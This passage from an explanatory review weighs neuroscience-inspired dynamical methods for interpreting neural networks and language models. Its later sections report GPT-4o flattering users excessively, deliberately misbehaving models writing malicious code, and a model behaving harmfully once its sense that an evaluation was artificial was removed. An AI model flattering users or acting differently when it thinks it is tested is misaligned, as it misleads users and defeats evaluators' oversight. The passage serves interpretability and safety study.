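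When the recording includes several units from a very long chain, one fitted eigenvalue approaches 1 and the others approach 0, as they would for a line attractor. The fits also recovered the true line attractor, and Qian and colleagues prove that for networks with symmetric connections, the method does not exaggerate the longest time constant when the recording is long enough. Because the method can find a line attractor whether or not one exists, finding one in a model fitted to a small sample of neurons is weak evidence that the brain has one.

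Fitting a model to recordings of part of a nonlinear network can produce other false attractors. Qian and colleagues recorded 5% or 10% of the units in networks with low-rank connections and tanh units, then tried four fitting methods. All four produced the wrong attractors, including limit cycles that the original networks lacked. In a further test, adding 200 hidden units to the fitted model to stand in for the unrecorded ones did not solve the problem. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* shows that reconstructions from very few neurons can vary widely with the details of the recording, even when the true equations are known.

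Knowledge of the wiring can help. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) fitted models to a simulated zebrafish with a known circuit, in which one population of neurons depends on input from another. An unconstrained model instead explained the first population's activity by connections within it, much as the two-unit fit did. A second model, given a list of the possible connections between the populations but not their strengths, recovered the pattern of signs and strengths. When both models were pushed to an extreme state and left to recover, the unconstrained model oscillated, which the known circuit did not do, while the constrained model followed the circuit closely.

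### Accurate predictions from the wrong dynamics

Versteeg and colleagues built a collection of systems for testing such fitted models. They first released it as the *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* and later renamed it a toolkit. They train a network on a task, convert its activity into random spikes from simulated neurons, and fit a second model to the spikes. Because they have the original network, they can check whether the fitted model has the same dynamics.

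The collection has five tasks:

- storing three bits
- the 15 tasks studied by Driscoll and colleagues
- moving a simulated arm with six muscles to a target while random forces disturb it
- storing a stimulus in the phase of an oscillation
- comparing two successive cues with nearly chaotic activity

Versteeg and colleagues score the fitted models on three main properties. Reconstruction is how well a model predicts the neurons' firing rates. Simplicity is whether the model's internal state contains only features of the original network's state. They measure this with State R², the share of variance in the model's state that a linear function of the original network's state can predict. Input accuracy, measured by Input R², is how well the inputs the model infers match the true ones.

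A model can reconstruct the rates perfectly and still contain features that the original system lacks. Suppose that 90% of the variance in the model's state matches the original and the other 10% lies along an extra direction that does not affect the predicted rates. The predictions can be perfect, but State R² is 0.9. On the three-bit task, models with only two internal variables predicted the rates poorly, while models with many variables predicted them well but tended to contain extra features.

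The phase task produced a more serious error. The original network stored the stimulus in the timing of its oscillation, but the fitted model appeared to store it in the average level of activity. As the researchers made the model larger, its reconstruction score rose from 0.68 to 0.77 and State R² fell from 0.97 to 0.92. Selecting a model by its predictions would therefore have favored one with a less accurate internal state. State R² also only weakly indicates the error, since 0.92 still looks like a good score.

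Unknown inputs make the problem worse. The one-bit unit h → tanh(2h) can stay at 0.958 without any input. The rule h → u, which sets the state to the current input u, has no memory, but it produces the same activity if we assume a constant input of 0.958. Versteeg and colleagues found this error when they fitted models to the three-bit task without giving them the inputs. Some models reproduced the network's activity almost exactly but had none of its fixed points, because the inferred inputs carried the remembered bits. Only models with accurate inputs had the expected arrangement of fixed points.

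Researchers cannot calculate Input R² for a brain whose inputs they don't know, and Versteeg and colleagues offer substitutes only for the other two scores. One tests whether a model predicts the spikes of neurons whose activity it was not given, and the other tests whether the model's internal state can be recovered from its predicted firing rates. But a model with no memory of its own could pass both tests.

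Knowing the inputs isn't always enough either. In the arm task, the models received the true inputs, including muscle lengths and hand position. Even a linear model, which had failed on the three-bit task, appeared to capture the network's activity, because the inputs already contained much of that activity's structure.

*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a single neuron simulated with the standard equations for nerve impulses. Among the models tested, recovering the neuron's hidden states did not establish that a model had the right mechanism.

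These benchmarks test whether a fitted model matches a network, but not whether fixed points are the right explanation of that network. Qian and colleagues' chain is a stronger test of the explanation because they built its mechanism by hand.

### What full access solves

Researchers studying artificial networks can avoid several of these errors. They can record every unit, so no hidden b can distort the result. They also know the inputs exactly, and they know the weights, so they can calculate the Jacobian instead of fitting a model to the activity. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the line attractors in the sentiment networks using the networks' own update rules, so the findings of Qian and colleagues do not undermine that result.

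However, discarding part of the state can bring the first error back. In the two-unit chain, suppose we record both units but keep only the first principal component, which explains 72% of the variance. Fitting the same kind of equation to this component gives w = 0.45 and a time constant of 1.8τ. These estimates are further from the truth than those from recording a alone.

In the large chain, too, Qian and colleagues found that models with few internal variables had a false line attractor, even with all 500 units recorded. Neuroscientists often choose the smallest number of variables that explains most of the variance, which here would have been at most two. A matrix fitted to a few principal components of a language model's states could be wrong for the same reason.

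Exact eigenvalues can also be misleading when a network is as non-normal as the chain. The chain's eigenvalues are all zero, yet it can hold a signal for a time proportional to its number of units.

Full access to a system does not supply a null model either. Researchers had to choose what to hold constant in the controls for rotations in motor cortex and in the comparison of trained with untrained language models. Full access also does not show what a signal, such as the processor's clock signal, does. Finding that out requires changing something and observing the effect.

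### Three causal tests

A researcher can displace the state in a chosen direction and let the original network run from there. If the network has a line attractor, a displacement along the line should last and one across it should decay. In the two-unit chain, a push of 1 to b raises a to a maximum of about 0.37 after a time of τ, and a then returns to zero. Qian and colleagues point out that it is unclear how precisely an experimenter would have to target stimulation in a brain to distinguish a line attractor from a chain. In an artificial network, a researcher can choose any displacement, but it should be small enough to keep the network near states it normally visits.

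**Removing a mode.** If a mode is responsible for a memory or a delay, removing its contribution from the state should remove that effect. Park and Rusch tested this in looped models. Removing an equally large contribution in another direction is a control. The test works only if the mode can be separated from the rest of the state. A pure feedforward chain has only one eigenvector, however many units it has, so its memory does not divide into separate modes.

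**Editing the weights.** Changing a network's weights tests whether a mechanism matters throughout a task, rather than at one moment. In a sentiment network, for example, one could lower the slowest eigenvalue from 0.999 to 0.99 while changing as little else as possible. A word 10 tokens before the end of a review would then keep about 90% of its influence, down from 99%. A word 100 tokens before the end would keep about 37%, down from 90%. The edit should therefore harm classification most for reviews whose important words come early, and random changes of the same size should not produce this pattern.

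Such a specific prediction matters because general damage is easy to cause, as the transistor lesions showed.

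## Whether AI needs a neuroscience

Engineers can push a network's state, remove a mode or edit a weight without knowing anything about brains, but Fernando and Guitchounts think AI researchers should still learn from neuroscience. In 2025 they proposed the name "the neuroscience of AI" for a branch of interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs. Researchers in this branch would treat activations as a population whose state changes over time, and would combine theory with large-scale data analysis. Fernando and Guitchounts expect this to help engineers build more reliable models, though as of 2025 it had not done so.

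They also set a high standard for understanding a network. One should be able to predict, in a wide range of cases, how changing the input or the model would affect the output. Their own measurements of Llama's layers don't meet this standard, because none of them predicts what the model would write.

### Levels of analysis

Two proposals go well beyond dynamics. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) and *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) both recommend using the levels of analysis associated with the vision scientist David Marr.

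He and his colleagues explain these levels with a cash register. At the computational level, we say what the machine does, which is add prices. At the algorithmic level, we say how it adds them, for example by adding decimal digits from right to left and carrying. At the implementation level, we describe the cogs or circuits that carry out the steps. Different algorithms can perform the same addition, and different hardware can run the same algorithm.

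He and colleagues apply the levels to deception by AI systems. The computational questions include what counts as lying for an AI system and why it lies in some situations and not others. The algorithmic questions include how the model represents the truth and the intention to mislead. At the implementation level, researchers look for the layers and units involved. They think most interpretability research has concentrated on implementation and neglected the computational questions.

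Vilas and colleagues insert a fourth level, for the basic operations from which an algorithm is built, and use the recall of facts as an example. A fact is a triple such as (France, capital, Paris), and the computational problem is to supply the third item given the first two. One candidate algorithm scores possible answers by their links to the subject, the relation and the two together, then combines the scores and picks the highest. Suppose that "France" gives 3 points each to "Paris" and "euro", and "capital" gives 2 points each to "Paris" and "London". If we ignore the score for the pair and add the other two, "Paris" scores highest with 5 points, followed by "euro" with 3 and "London" with 2. The basic operation could be a key-value memory, in which one vector detects a pattern in the input and a paired vector supplies the associated information. Both the attention layers and the feed-forward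 layers of a transformer can implement such a memory.

The line attractor in the sentiment networks also fits this scheme. The computational problem is to judge a review's sentiment, the algorithm adds up evidence from the words, and the line attractor is the basic operation that stores the total, implemented by the weights. Dynamics is one part of this multilevel explanation, so a researcher who finds an attractor still has to explain what the network uses it for.

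### Tools, concepts and standards of evidence

The proposals combine three claims: that neuroscientists' tools work on artificial networks, that their concepts apply to those networks, and that AI researchers should adopt their standards of evidence. One can accept any of these and reject the others.

The tools work in recurrent networks and looped transformers, though less well across layers with different weights. Neuroscience deserves only part of the credit, because much of the mathematics comes from dynamical systems theory, and Sussillo and Barak first demonstrated their fixed-point search on artificial networks.

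Concepts are riskier to borrow. Some early interpretability researchers studied single neurons, in keeping with the "neuron doctrine", the idea that the neuron is the basic unit of the nervous system. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) recounts that many neurons, in both artificial networks and brains, turned out to respond to several unrelated features. The borrowed concept misled AI researchers, and neuroscientists had run into the same problem.

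A borrowed measurement can also lose its meaning. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) is inspired by consciousness research, which associates rich brain dynamics with activity that is both coordinated and varied. A program can calculate a score for these properties from any table of activations. Researchers can check such a score in brains by comparing awake and unconscious people, but for a language model they need some other difference between conditions, established independently of the score, before they can interpret a high or low value.

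The case for shared standards of evidence is stronger. Vilas and colleagues recommend severe tests, which are tests that would probably expose a hypothesis if it were wrong. Suppose a method reports a line attractor in 95% of the networks that have one and in 90% of those that don't. If half of all networks have a line attractor, a positive result raises the probability that a network has one from 50% to only 51%. If the false-alarm rate were 10%, the same result would raise it to 90%. Vilas and colleagues suggest estimating how well a method detects errors by trying it on systems whose design is known. They also want each prediction to differ from what one would expect from an untrained model or a rival mechanism. The count of ten turns per unit in Llama was not a severe test, because a random walk makes about as many.

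However, these standards came from outside neuroscience. Vilas and colleagues borrow the idea of severe tests from the philosophy of science and say cognitive neuroscientists adopted it only recently. The dispute over rotations in the motor cortex and the failed analysis of a microprocessor show how badly neuroscientists needed such tests. AI researchers can learn from those mistakes and reuse the controls neuroscientists invented to catch them.

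### Parts or populations

Fernando and Guitchounts mainly criticize existing interpretability research for looking for parts. Some researchers look for circuits, small sets of connected components that together perform a function. Others train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, hoping that each feature stands for one concept. Fernando and Guitchounts think the circuits work has the same pitfalls as the old search for "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that each respond to one specific thing, such as one's grandmother. They also think that neither circuits nor sparse autoencoders explain how a whole population of units computes.

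This complaint applies only partly to sparse autoencoders, because each feature is a direction that can involve many units. The contrast with neuroscience is also misleading, because the disagreement is between two ideas from neuroscience. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces sparse autoencoders to earlier work on sparse coding, an idea that Fernando and Guitchounts themselves describe as part of neuroscience.

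A list of features can describe every state of a network correctly and still leave out how inputs affect later states. In the two-unit rule (a, b) → (a + b, b/2), listing a and b as the features would not show that an input to b eventually changes the memory twice as much as an equal input to a. A diagram with the connection strengths would contain this information, but the reader would have to add up the effects over many steps, while the left eigenvector gives the result directly. Dynamics is most useful where a network applies the same connections many times. In an ordinary transformer each layer runs once per token, so dynamics adds less to a careful circuit diagram.

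The best argument for studying a model's parts is that researchers can already use them to change what the model does. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its language model Claude and turned it up, and Claude steered every conversation to the bridge. By 2021 other researchers had removed trees from generated images by switching off certain neurons, and had stopped a game-playing agent from detecting one kind of enemy.

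An edit can succeed even when the explanation behind it is incomplete. Vilas and colleagues describe a study in which researchers located facts in certain middle layers of a GPT model but could not tell from a fact's location where to edit the model to change it. Locating a component shows that it matters, but predicting the effect of an edit also requires knowing what the component does.

Researchers can also make causal edits to the activity of whole populations of units. In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) looked for recurring patterns of activity across many units. They trained a small recurrent network on sequences containing ABCD, then replaced its state with the typical state after a particular letter. The network predicted C when given the state for A and the input B, and D when given the state for B and the input C. This result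 is nearly inevitable because a recurrent network's state and input together determine what it does next. The experiment mainly shows that the typical state is a good enough substitute for the exact one. A harder test would be to change part of the state and predict an output that the network had never produced in training.

### Starting from the top

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that researchers should mostly stop working upwards from neurons and circuits. They point out that meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere and that few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. They also doubt that anyone can compress a model of several terabytes into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp without leaving out the unusual cases in which models are most dangerous. Their evidence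 includes a study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, in which researchers spent months finding the components responsible for one task. Those components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott instead favour representation engineering, which they have used themselves. Researchers find a direction in a model's activations associated with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken the activity along it. Zou and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. According to He and colleagues, it draws on the "Hopfieldian" view in neuroscience, which explains cognition through the states of whole populations of neurons rather than the connections between individual cells.

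This makes representation engineering closely related to the dynamical approach. But although we can use a direction to change a model's state, we can't predict from the direction alone how long the change will last or how the later layers will transform it.

Forecasters can ignore molecules because temperature, pressure, wind and a few other quantities largely determine their own future values. High-level descriptions of networks may not have this property, which requires that any two states with the same description now also have the same description one step later. In the pair of averaging units, the average has the property because it never changes. In the rule (a, b) → (a + b, b/2), the value of a lacks it, because the states (0, 0) and (0, 0.1) have the same a now but not at the next step. Explaining a model by its "honesty" would therefore require checking whether two states with equal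 honesty scores go on to behave alike.

The argument from compression also applies to the top-down approach, since a description using a few directions misses unusual cases at least as easily as a circuit does. An explanation of one ability also need not summarise the entire model. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to such doubts that living things are harder to study than networks that engineers built, yet biologists do not give up on studying them. His comparison is fair with regard to access, but Barez and colleagues point out that engineers specify how a model learns, not what it learns.

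Neuroscientists have had the same argument, and Vilas and colleagues conclude that both sides promised too much. Some neuroscientists expected that a complete map of the brain's connections would reveal how it works. Researchers have fully mapped the few hundred neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, an example given by He and colleagues, but the map by itself did not explain the worm's behaviour. Researchers who start from a theory can also go wrong, because a different mechanism may produce the data they expected. Neuroscientists long knew which brain regions were involved in speech, but they understood what those regions did only after someone had proposed the steps of the computation. Vilas and colleagues therefore recommend working from data and from theory at the same time.

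### What decades of experience are worth

He and colleagues also argue that neuroscientists have relevant experience, since they have spent decades studying the brain, a large network that nobody designed to be understood, and AI researchers face the same kind of problem.

One reply is that neuroscientists developed many of their methods because they could not see most of the network. Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists what researchers can do with an artificial network that is difficult or impossible with a brain:

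- record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like
- read the strength of every connection
- study far fewer distinct neurons, because many share the same weights
- construct inputs that activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible
- silence neurons or edit individual connections
- work on exactly the same network as their colleagues

Sharing weights greatly reduces the number of distinct neurons in image networks. Olah compares about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex with about 1,000 distinct ones in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1. Language models share weights differently, using the same ones for every token.

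Olah advises researchers to exploit these advantages as much as possible, which is a good standard for judging borrowed methods. Calculating a Jacobian meets it by using the network's known weights. Fitting a linear rule to recorded states may still be worthwhile as a summary, but it ignores the weights, which are information a neuroscientist would love to have.

Another reply is that neuroscientists have not explained the brain. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's account of the Cosyne conference, notes that neuroscientists still debate how to compare two sets of neural recordings. Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a talk there asking neuroscientists to help study language models. He reportedly argued that language models are easier to study than brains, so if researchers can't explain the models, they probably can't explain brains either.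 The attendee agreed but did not think the talk went over well. Many in the audience wanted to understand animals, and the people most interested in intelligent systems of any kind had mostly moved to AI.

If language models are easier to study than brains, they are a good place to test neuroscientists' methods. This gives neuroscientists a reason to study AI, but it does not show that AI researchers need neuroscience.

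In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah also compares interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the network's parameters as the program and its architecture as the machine that runs it. Sharkey and colleagues similarly describe the work as breaking a network into components, proposing what each one does and testing the proposals. The choice of analogy doesn't determine the methods, since someone who thinks of a network as a program still needs an eigenvalue to find out how long it retains information about a word.

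### Describing and explaining

Supporters of dynamics value it partly because one short law can cover the behaviour of many units. The Haken–Kelso–Bunz model of two-handed movement is a famous case. If people wag both index fingers so that one finger bends while the other stretches, and gradually speed up, at some point they switch to bending both at once. The model describes only the phase difference φ between the fingers:

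dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

Both patterns are fixed points, with φ = 180° for alternating and φ = 0 for simultaneous movement. Near 180°, a small deviation grows or shrinks at the rate a − 4b. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the rate is −1, so the alternating pattern is stable. As the movement gets faster, b falls relative to a, and at b = 0.2 the rate is +0.2, so it becomes unstable. Near 0, the rate is −a − 4b, which is always negative, so simultaneous movement is stable at any speed.

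Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a dynamical or mathematical model explains a behaviour only if its elements plausibly correspond to elements of the mechanism, and that otherwise it only redescribes the behaviour. By this criterion the equation alone does not explain the switch, because φ is a relation between two fingers, and a and b do not yet stand for anything in the muscles or the nervous system.

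Accurate prediction does not answer this objection. Qian and colleagues fitted a line attractor model to the feedforward chain, and it reproduced the recorded activity very well even though the chain contained no line attractor.

Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, replies that some dynamical models explain without meeting Kaplan and Craver's criterion. They are minimal models, which show why systems with different parts behave alike. On this view, these models deliberately leave out the parts, because the differences between them do not affect the shared behavior.

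Delays near a fold illustrate Ross's view well. When a stable fixed point has just met a saddle and disappeared, the motion of any typical smooth system along its slow direction can be rescaled to dx/dt = ε + x², where ε is the distance past the fold. The time it takes to pass through is then

∫ dx/(ε + x²) = π/√ε.

This law holds for the single tanh unit and for those of Kim's looped transformers that have a fold. We could locate the fold from a full list of a transformer's weights, but we would need the general result to see why networks with such different parts slow down in the same way.

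Ross's argument supports a compact law only if someone shows that the details the law omits make no difference. In the feedforward chain those details do matter, and perturbing the chain once would show this.

Kaplan and Craver's objection is weaker for artificial networks when researchers derive the dynamics from the weights, because each entry of a Jacobian then corresponds to a definite effect of one unit on another. A mode is a combination of units rather than a single part, but Park and Rusch removed one as if it were a part and correctly predicted the change in settling time. The objection still applies to shapes measured without a rule or an intervention. We can know that a model straightens its path through a sentence without knowing what produces the straightening or what it is for.

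### A workspace in a language model

Neuroscientists have also given AI researchers ideas about what a network's states are for that don't involve attractors. One is global workspace theory, which holds that specialised processes in the brain work mostly in isolation and without awareness, and that information becomes conscious, in the sense that a person can report it and reason with it, when it enters a shared workspace that many other processes can read from.

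Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. They began with what the model is in a position to say, and calculated for each layer ℓ

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final state at the same token or a later one. They averaged over positions and 1,000 texts. Multiplying a state by J_ℓ and converting the result into scores for words gives a list of words that the state tends to make the model say, now or later. They call this method the Jacobian lens.

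Earlier studies used the same kind of derivative to measure stability and the growth of disturbances, but here it shows what the model is disposed to talk about. Gurnee and colleagues average it across contexts to play down effects that occur in only a few of them. If an activation raises the score of "France" by 2 in every context, its average effect is 2. If it raises the score by 10 in one context out of a hundred and does nothing in the rest, the average is 0.1, so it barely registers in the lens. Averaging would also hide an activation that raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half. The basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

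Only a few of these word directions are strongly active at any moment. Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for the states that such small combinations can produce. When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, 9 and then 7 appeared in the J-space, although the model wrote neither number.

In their most informative experiment, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage, and left the rest of the state unchanged. When asked about the language, the model answered "French", and it gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello" and the franc as the old currency. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. General damage would not produce this combination, so the experiment supports a distinction between information the model can report and information it uses automatically.

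Anthropic, which developed Claude and carried out the study, invited outside scientists to comment. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see close parallels with global workspace theory, which they helped develop. Their commentary is well informed but not fully independent, because they discussed the work with one of the researchers while it was under way, and the researchers ran some of the analyses in response to their questions.

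They also identify several differences, including that the J-space is not a separate population of cells and that it can hold about 25 words at once, compared with three or four items in most estimates of human working memory. But many of the words overlap in meaning, and a later analysis reduced them to about six coherent ideas across the layers.

The parallel is weakest on dynamics. When a stimulus becomes conscious, brain activity suddenly amplifies itself after about a quarter of a second and settles into a sustained state, a process neuroscientists call ignition. A slightly weaker stimulus produces a wave of activity that dies away. Dehaene and Naccache suggest showing a model images of gradually increasing contrast and checking whether the J-space switches on abruptly. A later analysis found something similar. Early layers represented ambiguous evidence as ambiguous, and later layers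 quickly settled on one interpretation.

However, a switch can be abrupt without self-amplification. The function 1/(1 + e^(−50x)) has no feedback, yet it turns an input of −0.1 into 0.007 and an input of 0.1 into 0.993. In the brain, recurrent loops sustain the ignited state. A transformer has no such loop within one pass, because its layers run once in order, though a model that writes text does feed each new token back to itself. The functional side of the theory therefore transferred to Claude better than the dynamical side. We would expect the reverse if dynamics were the main thing AI researchers had to learn from neuroscience.

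### Practical use

In August 2025 Potts, who defends interpretability research, conceded that he knew of no case where it had succeeded in AI safety. His example was OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which began to flatter users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for the flattery. Potts would rely on adversarial testing of behaviour for the near future and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

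So far, engineers have more to gain from the dynamical methods, mainly in models that repeat their layers. Small looped models with a contracting linear part kept their predictions steady over extra passes, while otherwise similar models without one got worse. On Sudoku, a model whose stopping rule ignores harmless rotations finished in fewer passes and with fewer wrong answers than a model with the ordinary rule. Ordinary transformers don't repeat their layers, and the main possible use of the methods there is detecting errors. Detectors based on trajectories beat linear probes on several benchmarks, but they did worse than the language model's own probabilities at spotting a single altered fact.

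None of these comparisons shows whether a trajectory reveals a danger that simpler methods miss. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that sparse autoencoders, another tool for studying a network's internals, did worse than a simple baseline when Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful intent in users' requests, and that the company then gave them lower priority. A useful test of the dynamical approach would compare a trajectory detector with a linear probe and a text-only classifier on that task.

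The workspace study is more relevant to safety. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to two models deliberately trained to misbehave. In one that was prone to writing malicious code, the lens revealed words such as "secretly" and "trick". In other tests, it showed that a model represented an evaluation as artificial, and removing those representations could lead the model to behave harmfully when it had not done so before. The deliberately trained models are a fair check of the method because the researchers knew what was wrong with them, but an auditor of a new model would not know which words to look for.

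Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the corresponding concepts from the J-space largely reversed the improvement. The researchers predicted this practical result from their account of the workspace, which is based on an idea from neuroscience. One successful prediction is far from meeting Fernando and Guitchounts's standard, which requires such predictions in a wide range of cases.

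Recent reviews give the dynamical approach little prominence. Sharkey and colleagues say that mechanistic interpretability as a whole is still far from meeting most of its scientific and engineering goals. Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding models makes them safer, and organise the field around features, circuits, probes, steering and training. Their chapter on dynamics is about how models change as they learn, and no chapter or section heading refers to the dynamics of activations. Their history of the field does include an early example of the approach from 1991, when Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis to a simple recurrent network and followed its state as it read a sentence word by word. His network used the same weights for every word, so he did not have to deal with an update rule that changes from layer to layer.
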